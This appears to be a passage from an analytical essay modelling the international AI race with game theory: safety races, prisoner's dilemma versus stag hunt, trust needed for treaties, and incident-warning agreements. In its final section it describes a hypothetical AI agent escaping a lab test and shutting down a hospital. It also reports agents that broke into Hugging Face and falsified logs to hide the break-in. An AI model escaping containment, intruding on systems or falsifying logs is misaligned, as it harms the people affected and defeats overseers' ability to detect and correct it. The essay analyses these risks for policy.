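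A similar rule would change the race above. Suppose a tenth of the prize came from using the technology in the rival's territory, and the rival refused to allow it if the winner had been careless. Then T would fall from 5.1 to 4.54, just below the 4.65 that each side gets when both are careful. Mutual carelessness would remain an equilibrium, but mutual care would become one too, and two states that trusted each other could choose it.

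Rivals building a strategic technology have little access to withhold from each other. A state doesn't need its rival's permission to use AI to break codes or plan a military campaign. Much of the value of such a system lies in what it can do to the rival, which would be unlikely to allow the system into its territory anyway. AI products for sale are closer to the airline case, since a government can keep a foreign chatbot out of its market. A rival can therefore withhold more of the benefit from a winner that wants customers than from one that wants military power.

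A strategic race may also happen only once. If the first winner gets a lead that nobody can close, the loser has no later race in which to retaliate. If the same two states instead ran the race above repeatedly, the threat of permanent carelessness by the other would keep each careful at any discount factor δ above (5.1 − 4.65)/(5.1 − 2.9), or about 0.2, so even a very impatient government would comply.

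### How rivalry and information change care

In the example, each state is either careful or careless. Formal models let the amount of care vary. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the first to formalise a race to the bottom in AI safety were Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. (A journal version followed in 2016.)

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ (mu), and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds,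 and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one where no team knows any capability, not even its own. If a team lowers *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, so it loses ε/*n*. Gain and loss balance when

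*s* = μ/(*en*).

If this is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, *s* is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, *s* would fall to 0.2. Halving the enmity between the original two teams would raise *s* to 1 and eliminate the danger. A larger μ also helps, because skill then matters more to winning than taking risks does.

More surprisingly, information usually makes things worse. The table shows the chance of disaster that the model's formulas give for two teams.

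| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot (μ = 2), high enmity (*e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters a lot (μ = 2), lower enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Skill matters little (μ = 0.5), high enmity (*e* = 1) | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Skill matters little (μ = 0.5), lower enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

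When both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team lowers its safety just far enough that the weaker one no longer wants to undercut it. If it leads by Δ, it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if the lead is larger than *e*. Two teams that learn they are almost level therefore take almost no precautions. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, so a disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which means every team was weak.

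If this result held generally, it would be awkward for arms control, because inspections tell rivals how close they are. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score wins for certain, however small the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model of two states, the chance that a state wins is

1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two states' scores and *m* measures how *decisive* the race is. With *m* = 1, a state that leads by 0.5 wins 62% of the time. With *m* = 10, it wins 99% of the time.

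More decisive races are usually more dangerous, for the same reason the 80% mattered in the example. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are close cut corners, while those that are far apart compete less. Public knowledge of both capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. When luck plays a larger part, openness makes the race safer. So it matters a good deal whether a small lead in AI would bring a lasting advantage, which can't be determined from these models.

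The race also becomes more dangerous if the loser, as well as the winner, can cause an accident. The winner's precautions then protect everyone less, so each state has less reason to take its own.

### A bargain between the leader and the laggard

In both models, competitors choose a safety level only once, so nobody can respond to a breach. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that information can also help in a race with many rounds, because states need it to check whether others are keeping an agreement. They argue that information does harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model because the model assumes that teams know exactly what they must do to outdo each other, and that doing slightly more guarantees a win. They doubt that these assumptions hold for AI while nobody knows what a decisive breakthrough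 would take.

The model has a leader and a laggard, each of whom decides in every round whether to do research. Research costs money. It sometimes yields a discovery, which is useful immediately, and sometimes causes a failure that harms both sides. After an unknown number of discoveries, one side reaches "transformative AI", which benefits that side and harms the other in every later round.

Under one proposal, the laggard stops its research and the leader shares one older discovery for each new one it makes, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on. The leader benefits because it is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard benefits because it gains knowledge without doing the research. Both also suffer fewer failures, since only one of them experiments.

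The leader could pay the laggard in money instead, but that deal can fail. Each new discovery puts the leader further ahead and gives it less to fear from a renewed race, so at some point it stops paying. The laggard can foresee this and starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects that and stops paying even earlier, so in the end neither side agrees to the deal. Sharing technology, by contrast, keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to race to remain credible. In other cases only payments work, for example when discoveries come so slowly that the laggard can expect the payments to last a long time.

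The two sides accept the deal only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical case, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, and a leader three or more ahead prefers not to share, so both accept only when the gap is two. When Stafford and Trager assume that losing the race is less harmful, the leader refuses to share at any gap. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier, because they give the leader more reason to keep a close rival out of the race. No deal is possible if everyday AI advances are worth too much, and if they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without one.

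The deal can survive poor monitoring for some values of the model's parameters. A laggard that does research in secret still has to fund it, and a failure would reveal it. If transformative AI is a long way off, the small chance of winning may not be worth the expense and the risk of exposure.

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which gives the proposal its name, inspects these states and helps them run their reactors safely. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons. Other states objected that they would get nothing in return, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in 1968 only after the drafters added articles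 on peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

Scholars disagree about how much of this the technology explains. Many states also had an ally's nuclear protection. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that joined the NPT. Some studies find that states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, though one of them finds that NPT members are less likely to start a weapons programme.

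The NPT also required less of the laggards than a bargain over AI would. The leading states already had the bomb, and other states knew roughly what living with that meant. In the model, the laggard helps a rival win a prize that will permanently harm the laggard, and the rival can stop sharing once it has won, which is Powell's problem of promises about future power. A small state may accept because it would have lost the race anyway. The United States or China would probably have to be much further behind than either wants to believe before accepting. The bargain also reduces the number of states that race without making the leader more careful, since accidents in the model come from doing research at all, not from rushing it.

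The leading developer might also slow down without a deal. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that developers slow down so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this idea with two firms that can each choose any speed from a pause to an all-out race, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. In one pattern of play, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what the safety research covers, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up, while the firm behind always races. But a race without pauses remains an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. Better funding for safety research would not be enough on its own, because a firm also has to expect its rival to pause.

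### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 340 people completed a two-player race online. Each player represented a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

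Players also earned points in each round.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Taken alone, a round is a deadlock, because both players earn more when both choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe. The risk of a setback at the end of the race might deter them from choosing Unsafe, because a setback wipes out all of the winner's earnings from the race. This risk is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only the winner can suffer a setback, and it doesn't harm the rival.

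A single Unsafe choice in nine rounds would also have won the race, and the whole prize, against a rival who always chose Safe. In the 60% group, that choice carried a risk of only about 7%.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, where players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

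The clearest of the other patterns was that players copied their rivals. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Being behind also seemed to make players more likely to choose Unsafe. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds by about a third.

The second finding, that people take more risks when they fall behind, gave the study its title, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that people copy a rival's risks. The effect is barely statistically significant when the analysis accounts for players' first choices (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of position is reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that the results are associations and do not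 prove that one round's choice caused the next.

Tit-for-tat means copying the other side, so copying could support restraint as well as a race. A government that sees its rival take care may take more care itself. But governments can't see a rival's choices as easily as the players in the experiment could. A government's carelessness can also harm other countries, and the experiment left out that harm, although it is one side of the safety-performance trade-off.

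### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how language models played the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han co-authored the paper, so it is not an independent check. The table shows how often each group of players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
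| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano has almost the same average as people, but it responds differently to its rival. Pham and colleagues found that the rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but a poor predictor of GPT-5.4-nano's choices. People also varied much more among themselves than most of the models did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, whereas people's choices hardly depended on the risk.

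Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players to see whether those in last place took more risks. GPT-5-nano did, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% in the lead. This may be partly because choosing Unsafe more often helps players take the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position. These results don't settle whether falling behind makes players reckless.

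The wording of the prompt mattered far more than position. Describing the executive as very risk-seeking instead of very cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding on only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The larger models may have understood it better.

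These results may matter to anyone planning to have language models advise on such decisions, but they are very weak evidence about governments. Governments decide through arguments among ministries, companies and voters, and may have years to reconsider. The human players were individuals playing for a few pounds. Neither experiment let players talk, sign an agreement or inspect each other's work, so neither can show whether states that could do these things would take more care.

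## Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

Rivals in AI choose both how careful to be and whether to build the most powerful systems at all. Many people think the choice of whether to build is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a treaty against building would fail if the game were played only once, unless someone enforced it. If it is a stag hunt instead, enough trust could hold the treaty together. Which game it is depends mainly on how likely a builder is to lose control of its system, and on how bad that would be compared with what it hopes to gain.

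### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case against a treaty in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, to give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. He thinks a lead of a few months could be enough. In his view, any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see this advantage. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because countries could too easily break out of one.

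He compares an agreement to hold back on AI with the nuclear treaties of the 1980s. Those treaties left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by rapidly building more would have gained far less than it would have under a complete ban. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, he argues, an agreement to hold back would be as unstable as a complete ban on nuclear weapons. He would rather see the United States gain a wide lead and, once the result is clear, offer China a deal that includes a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. China would then depend on a promise about future power, and on Powell's account the stronger side has little reason to keep such a promise.

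Aschenbrenner does not use the term "prisoner's dilemma", but he mentions two motives for racing that game theorists separate. One is the incentive to race ahead of a rival that holds back (T > R). The other is the fear that the rival will race (P > S). States in a stag hunt also have this fear, so only the first motive distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt.

Others do use the term "prisoner's dilemma". Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI, and say in a footnote that "we are in a prisoner's dilemma". *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) bases its prisoner's dilemma partly on Jervis's work on the security dilemma,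 though Jervis started from a stag hunt.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) criticizes the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. According to the paper, that case assumes that someone can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. The paper represents this view as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 for holding back alone. These numbers only rank the outcomes, so a model is needed to explain the ranking.

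### RAND's model

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss *c* from accidents, misuse or war.

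A country that accelerates alone improves its expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a stag hunt if *c* is larger. (Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game.) With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2, the threshold for *c* is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4.

| One country's choice | Payoff if *c* = 1 | Payoff if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
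| Accelerates alone (T) | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Both keep the baseline pace (R) | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 5 | 3 |
| Keeps the baseline pace alone (S) | 2.6 | 0.6 |

The report's title therefore describes only half of its result. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate *c*, so they do not claim to know which game the United States and China are playing. They say the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if both believe the benefits of being first outweigh the risks.

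The model also assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, whatever the two choose, so restraint means building it more slowly and carefully. The model therefore can't show whether two countries could agree not to build AGI at all. Abraham and colleagues say later work could relax this assumption.

### When nobody has to build it

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, drops the assumption. In its model, each side either builds superintelligence or doesn't. If neither builds it, nothing changes and both get 0. If only one builds it, that side wins the race, and if both do, each has an even chance of winning. The winner loses control of its system with probability *q*, and then both sides get −D. Otherwise, the winner gets W and the other side gets −W.

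The gains and losses from rivalry cancel out when both build, because each side is as likely to win as to lose. That leaves these payoffs:

- T = (1 − *q*)W − *q*D
- R = 0
- P = −*q*D
- S = −(1 − *q*)W − *q*D

P is always above S as long as *q* is below 1, so a side that expects its rival to build will build too. Whether it would also build if the rival held back depends on T. T falls below 0 when

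*q* > W/(W + D).

The game is a stag hunt when the risk of losing control is above this crossover, and a prisoner's dilemma when it is below. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W), the crossover is 1/10, or 10%. At a risk of 5%, building alone is worth 0.95W − 0.45W = 0.5W, so each side is tempted to do it. At 20%, it is worth 0.8W − 1.8W = −W, so a state that broke the treaty would be worse off even if nobody found out.

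The post is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent for AGI. A state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but people who fear AGI think that building it is the same act as firing it. Ash concludes that a treaty makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. The post accepts the comparison but draws a different conclusion. Building nuclear weapons is a prisoner's dilemma, because it gives a state an advantage over an unarmed rival at a modest cost. Firing them at a rival that can fire back is a stag hunt, because the attacker suffers too. Building superintelligence is like firing them if the builder is likely enough to lose control of it. That risk need not exceed 50% if losing control would be worse than winning would be good.

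No experiment can settle how bad losing control would be compared with how good winning would be. A reader of the post objects that the winner might gain the resources of the whole future, which could make W at least as large as D. If losing control were instead 99 times as bad as winning is good, the crossover would be 1%.

### How much trust a treaty needs

The post holds that in a stag hunt a treaty "doesn't need enforcement, strictly speaking" once each side is sure that the other will comply. How sure they have to be follows from the same payoffs. (The post does not calculate this, and the arithmetic that follows is not its author's.)

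Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Building improves a side's position in the rivalry by (1 − *q*)W either way. Against a rival that holds back, it wins instead of leaving things as they are, and against a rival that builds, it gets an even chance instead of certain defeat. But building adds the danger *q*D only if the rival holds back, because otherwise the rival's system would create the same danger. A side therefore does better to hold back only if *pq*D is at least (1 − *q*)W, or

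*p* ≥ (1 − *q*)W/(*q*D).

The table uses D = 9W. In the last column, losing the race is three times as bad as winning it is good.

| Chance of losing control (*q*) | Trust needed if losing costs W | Trust needed if losing costs 3W |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% | 90% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% |

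As the post points out, the fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because how bad it is to lose affects neither T nor R. But the fear still matters, because it means each side needs more trust that the other will cooperate.

The table also weakens one of the post's more hopeful arguments. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, and the post concludes that cooperation with China should be possible given such leaders' own estimates. If D = 9W, leaders who put the risk at exactly 10% would have to be certain that China was complying. At 20%, a less than 50% chance of compliance would be enough. A modest change in the estimated risk therefore matters more here than whether the race is called a prisoner's dilemma.

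Similarly, in RAND's model, a country keeps to the baseline pace only if it believes the other will too with a probability of at least (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*, which is 2.4/3 = 80% in the example with *c* = 3. In both models, the required probability is the private gain from racing divided by the harm racing does to everyone.

### States that only want to be safe

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued earlier, and for different reasons, that the race is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. It accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argues that this assumption makes racing extremely dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system that could defeat the world's armies would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and progress fast enough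 to outpace every rival would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country.

These dangers add up. Suppose a government puts the chance of losing control at 8%, just below the crossover in the example. If its project also has a 5% chance of provoking a war that would be equally bad, the chance of at least one of these disasters is 1 − 0.92 × 0.95, or about 13%, which is above the crossover.

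Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt even at much lower risks, because they assume that states want survival and security, not dominance. Under that assumption, winning has no value in itself, so a state that is sure its rival won't build has no reason to build, however small the danger.

They also argue that a treaty could work with far from perfect verification and would probably need no enforcement. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. A state therefore does better on average by holding back if the chance that its rival will also hold back is above 1/9, or about 11%.

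The payoff table makes mutual racing look terrible, but in another of their examples the main fear is being second. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. So it builds, despite the danger to humanity. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not build.

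Katzke and Futerman are right that verification never has to be perfect in a stag hunt. Governments can accept less reliable verification if they consider domination by a rival less bad than extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing Teller's worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. A government that refused to accept defeat whatever the consequences would need much more reassurance than Compton did.

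### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Edward Roussel and colleagues, adds a leader and a laggard. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. Racing improves a state's chance of winning. If the two states are equal and technological uncertainty is low, a state that races against one that pauses wins 82% of the time.

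The game falls into one of four "worlds", depending on *C* and on the gap between the states. The table gives the ranges that the paper's formulas produce for two equal states, and for a leader that would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| World | Stable outcome | *C* for equal states | *C* with a 90% leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
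| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

The Trust world is a stag hunt, and the prisoner's dilemma is one of the games in the Preemption world. Greater uncertainty about the technology makes a pause easier, because racing improves a state's odds of winning less. If that uncertainty doubled, each of two equal states would pause whatever the other did once *C* exceeded about 2.2. A smaller prize for winning also makes a pause easier.

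Subversion is a serious objection to any treaty that relies on shared fear. Suppose *C* is 2. The leader would rather pause, because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe. But the laggard has only a 10% chance of winning if both pause, and racing raises that to 33%, so it races despite the risk.

The laggard gambles because, in this model, both states pause for safety but one still wins the race. If the treaty instead stopped anyone from building superintelligence, the laggard would lose nothing by complying. In the LessWrong model, if D = 9W, the chance of losing control is 20%, and the leader would win 80% of the time if both built, then the leader needs 56% trust to hold back. The laggard needs only 24%, since it would probably lose a race. So a treaty that prevents both states from building superintelligence should appeal most to the state that is behind,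 while one that only makes the race safer may lead that state to cheat.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly believe the catastrophe would do serious harm. They cite warnings by scientists, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. This is evidence that concern has spread, but not that it outweighs decision-makers' desire to win the race. Governments can also reverse such steps. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but Druzin and colleagues note that the Trump administration revoked it.

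### When the two sides see different risks

Each government acts on its own estimate of *q*. Suppose one government's estimate is 20% and the other's is 5%, and D = 9W for both. The government with the 5% estimate will build whatever its rival does. The other can foresee this, so it builds too, although it would gladly have kept a treaty. The treaty can hold only if the less worried government also fears losing control enough to keep it.

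Researchers' estimates fall on both sides of the 10% crossover. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. The preprint's 15% figure is a judgement based on such surveys, which also count the permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe.

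Distrust raises the threshold further. A government that expects its rival to comply with probability *p* will build unless *q* is above W/(W + *p*D). If *p* is 30% and D = 9W, the threshold is 27%, compared with 10% with full trust. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that China favours limits on AI because it intends to cheat while the United States complies, as they say the Soviet Union did with nuclear treaties. An American official who believed this would want to race at almost any plausible level of risk.

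Their other explanation for China's interest is that China is behind in several critical areas. That motive is less friendly, but China could still be sincere. A country that is behind has good reason to want a freeze, and it may have good reason to keep to one if its rival does. Still, a government that meant to cheat would also propose a treaty, so by Aumann's argument the United States can learn very little from the proposal alone.

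### When both sides would rather race

The payoffs so far assume that one side can gain from superintelligence only at the other's expense, but it might also cure diseases and make everyone richer. Suppose a controlled system brings each side an extra benefit of W, whoever builds it, and D is still 9W. If *q* is below 10%, both sides then prefer a race to a mutual halt, and the game is a deadlock. Between 10% and about 18% it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above that it is a stag hunt.

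This probably overstates the case for racing, because a halt may only delay the benefits until researchers know how to build the system safely. The extra benefit should then include only what people gain by having the system sooner. But a halt is worth the wait only if it makes the system safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the counterargument that safety researchers need ever more capable systems to study and to help with the work, though they do not accept it as a reason to race. If safety research stalled during a halt, *q* would be no lower at the end.

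It is hard to tell from public statements which of these games a government thinks it is in. President Trump has said that the United States started the AI race and is "going to win it", according to the essay *Please Don’t Win the AI Race*. A leader might say this in a deadlock, in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a stag hunt with a distrusted rival. A better test would be whether the government would accept a mutual halt if it knew the other side would comply. A refusal would indicate a deadlock.

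### When the lead decides nothing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of the race could dominate everyone else. If it couldn't, they say, losing would be much less frightening, because the loser might catch up and other countries could unite against the winner.

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find hidden submarines and send tiny drones to sabotage missiles before anyone can launch them. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole arsenal. Governments can disconnect their launch systems from outside networks, and an attack that missed a small part of a large arsenal could leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General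 Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly give more people access to destructive capabilities. Nobody can test in advance how AGI would affect the nuclear balance, so governments will act on what they fear it could do.

If winning is worth only half as much and D stays the same, the crossover falls from 10% to about 5%, and the trust needed at a 12% risk falls from 81% to 41%. But D may fall too. The reverse of Katzke and Futerman's argument suggests that a system too weak to overpower a foreign army may also be too weak to overpower its makers. If W and D both halve, neither the crossover nor the required trust changes. Doubts about the lead therefore strengthen the case for restraint only if a system could cause a catastrophe without being able to win a war, for instance by helping terrorists to make a biological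 weapon.

If the lead isn't decisive, the loser might finish its own system later, which could also increase the danger. The LessWrong post assumes that only the first system matters. Suppose instead that two builders each run a separate risk *q* of causing the catastrophe. With D = 9W, a state does better to hold back even if its rival builds, as long as *q* is above W/D, or about 11%. Between 10% and 11% the game is still a stag hunt, but above that neither side needs to trust the other. This case is the most favourable for a treaty, but it only applies if the winner cannot or will not stop the loser's project.

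### Companies, other countries and time

Companies build most of these AI systems, but the models treat governments as the decision-makers. Abraham and colleagues make the strong assumption that each country guides its companies. If American companies are in a prisoner's dilemma with one another, their government can enforce restraint, but states have no government over them that could do the same. Roussel and colleagues also note that an American governing party has to think about the next presidential election, which may lead it to choose what is worse for the country in the long run.

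More than two countries may be able to race. If a state has five capable rivals and thinks each is 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all five do is 59%, assuming they decide independently. That would be enough for the state to hold back too if the risk of losing control were 20%, but not if it were 12%. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) models larger groups that avoid disaster if enough members cooperate. This fits some safety measures, but a ban on superintelligence would require almost everyone able to build it to comply.

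Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it crucial that a state which races makes its rivals more likely to race. A model in which states choose only once, at the same time, cannot include this effect. Abraham and colleagues extend RAND's model to many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. In their version, if either country accelerates, both accelerate from the next round on.

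The earlier example with *c* = 1 is a prisoner's dilemma when played once. Suppose it is repeated, and that fast and slow development earn the same until AGI arrives. A country that accelerates first gains its advantage of 2.4 only if AGI arrives in that round, before the other responds. If the chance of that is 10%, the head start is worth 0.24 on average. This is less than the shared cost of 1 that accelerating brings on, so the country does better to comply. The agreement holds as long as the chance is below 1/2.4, or about 42% a round. The limit would be lower if faster development also earned more money before AGI arrived.

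A round here is the time one country needs to notice that the other has sped up and to speed up in response. If that takes a month and AGI is years away, the countries might show restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. But if AI systems begin to improve themselves so quickly that the race could end within that month, the countries are back to playing a single round.

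## Whether AI agreements could hold without an enforcer

An agreement on AI might only require states to warn each other about accidents, or it might require them to stop their most valuable research. The more a state could gain by breaking an agreement, the harder the agreement is to sustain. The table sorts five kinds of agreement by this potential gain, starting with the easiest to sustain.

| Agreement | What a state gains by breaking it | What could hold it |
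|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | It hides an embarrassing failure | The danger that others mistake the accident for an attack |
| Shared test methods | Very little | Results that each side can compare with the other's |
| Human control of military decisions | Faster decisions in battle | Each side's distrust of its own machines |
| Safety standards | Faster development | Access to markets, and fear of a disaster |
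| A pause in development | Possibly a lasting lead | Detection early enough for others to respond |

In 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for incident warnings, and the American side announced an understanding on military decisions. They made only general statements on safety standards.

### Incident warnings and shared tests

After Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for communicating with China about incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. It is not clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and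 China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

An incident channel doesn't need much enforcement, because silence can be dangerous for the state whose system has gone wrong. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in a Chinese laboratory and shuts down an American hospital. If China says nothing, the United States may trace the attack and conclude that it was deliberate. Suppose admitting the accident would do China 1 unit of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrets, while being taken for an attacker would do it 20. If a call would prevent the misunderstanding, China is better off calling as long as it sees more than a 5% chance that the United States would otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

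But a government that had ordered the attack would also say it was an accident, so by Aumann's argument the United States learns very little from the call alone. The call is more convincing if it comes before the Americans have noticed anything, or if the caller explains how to stop the agent, because an attacker would have to give up the attack to send the same message.

A government also can't report an accident it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both governments would first need rules making their AI companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Even the companies may not find out straight away. When hundreds of agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they tried to hide the break-in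 by falsifying logs. Triolo added that how long the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. For example, a report that explains exactly how an agent escaped may also reveal what the agent can do.

Agreements to use the same test methods should be at least as easy to keep. Suppose two countries use the same test of whether an AI model can break into a power company's network. A country that drops the test saves very little and can no longer compare its results with the other's, so it immediately loses the benefit of coordinating, much as it would by leaving a common radio plan. But using the same test doesn't oblige anyone to act on the result. If a company has to delay its model when it fails, the test has become a safety standard, and the company's government has a reason to be lenient with the company.

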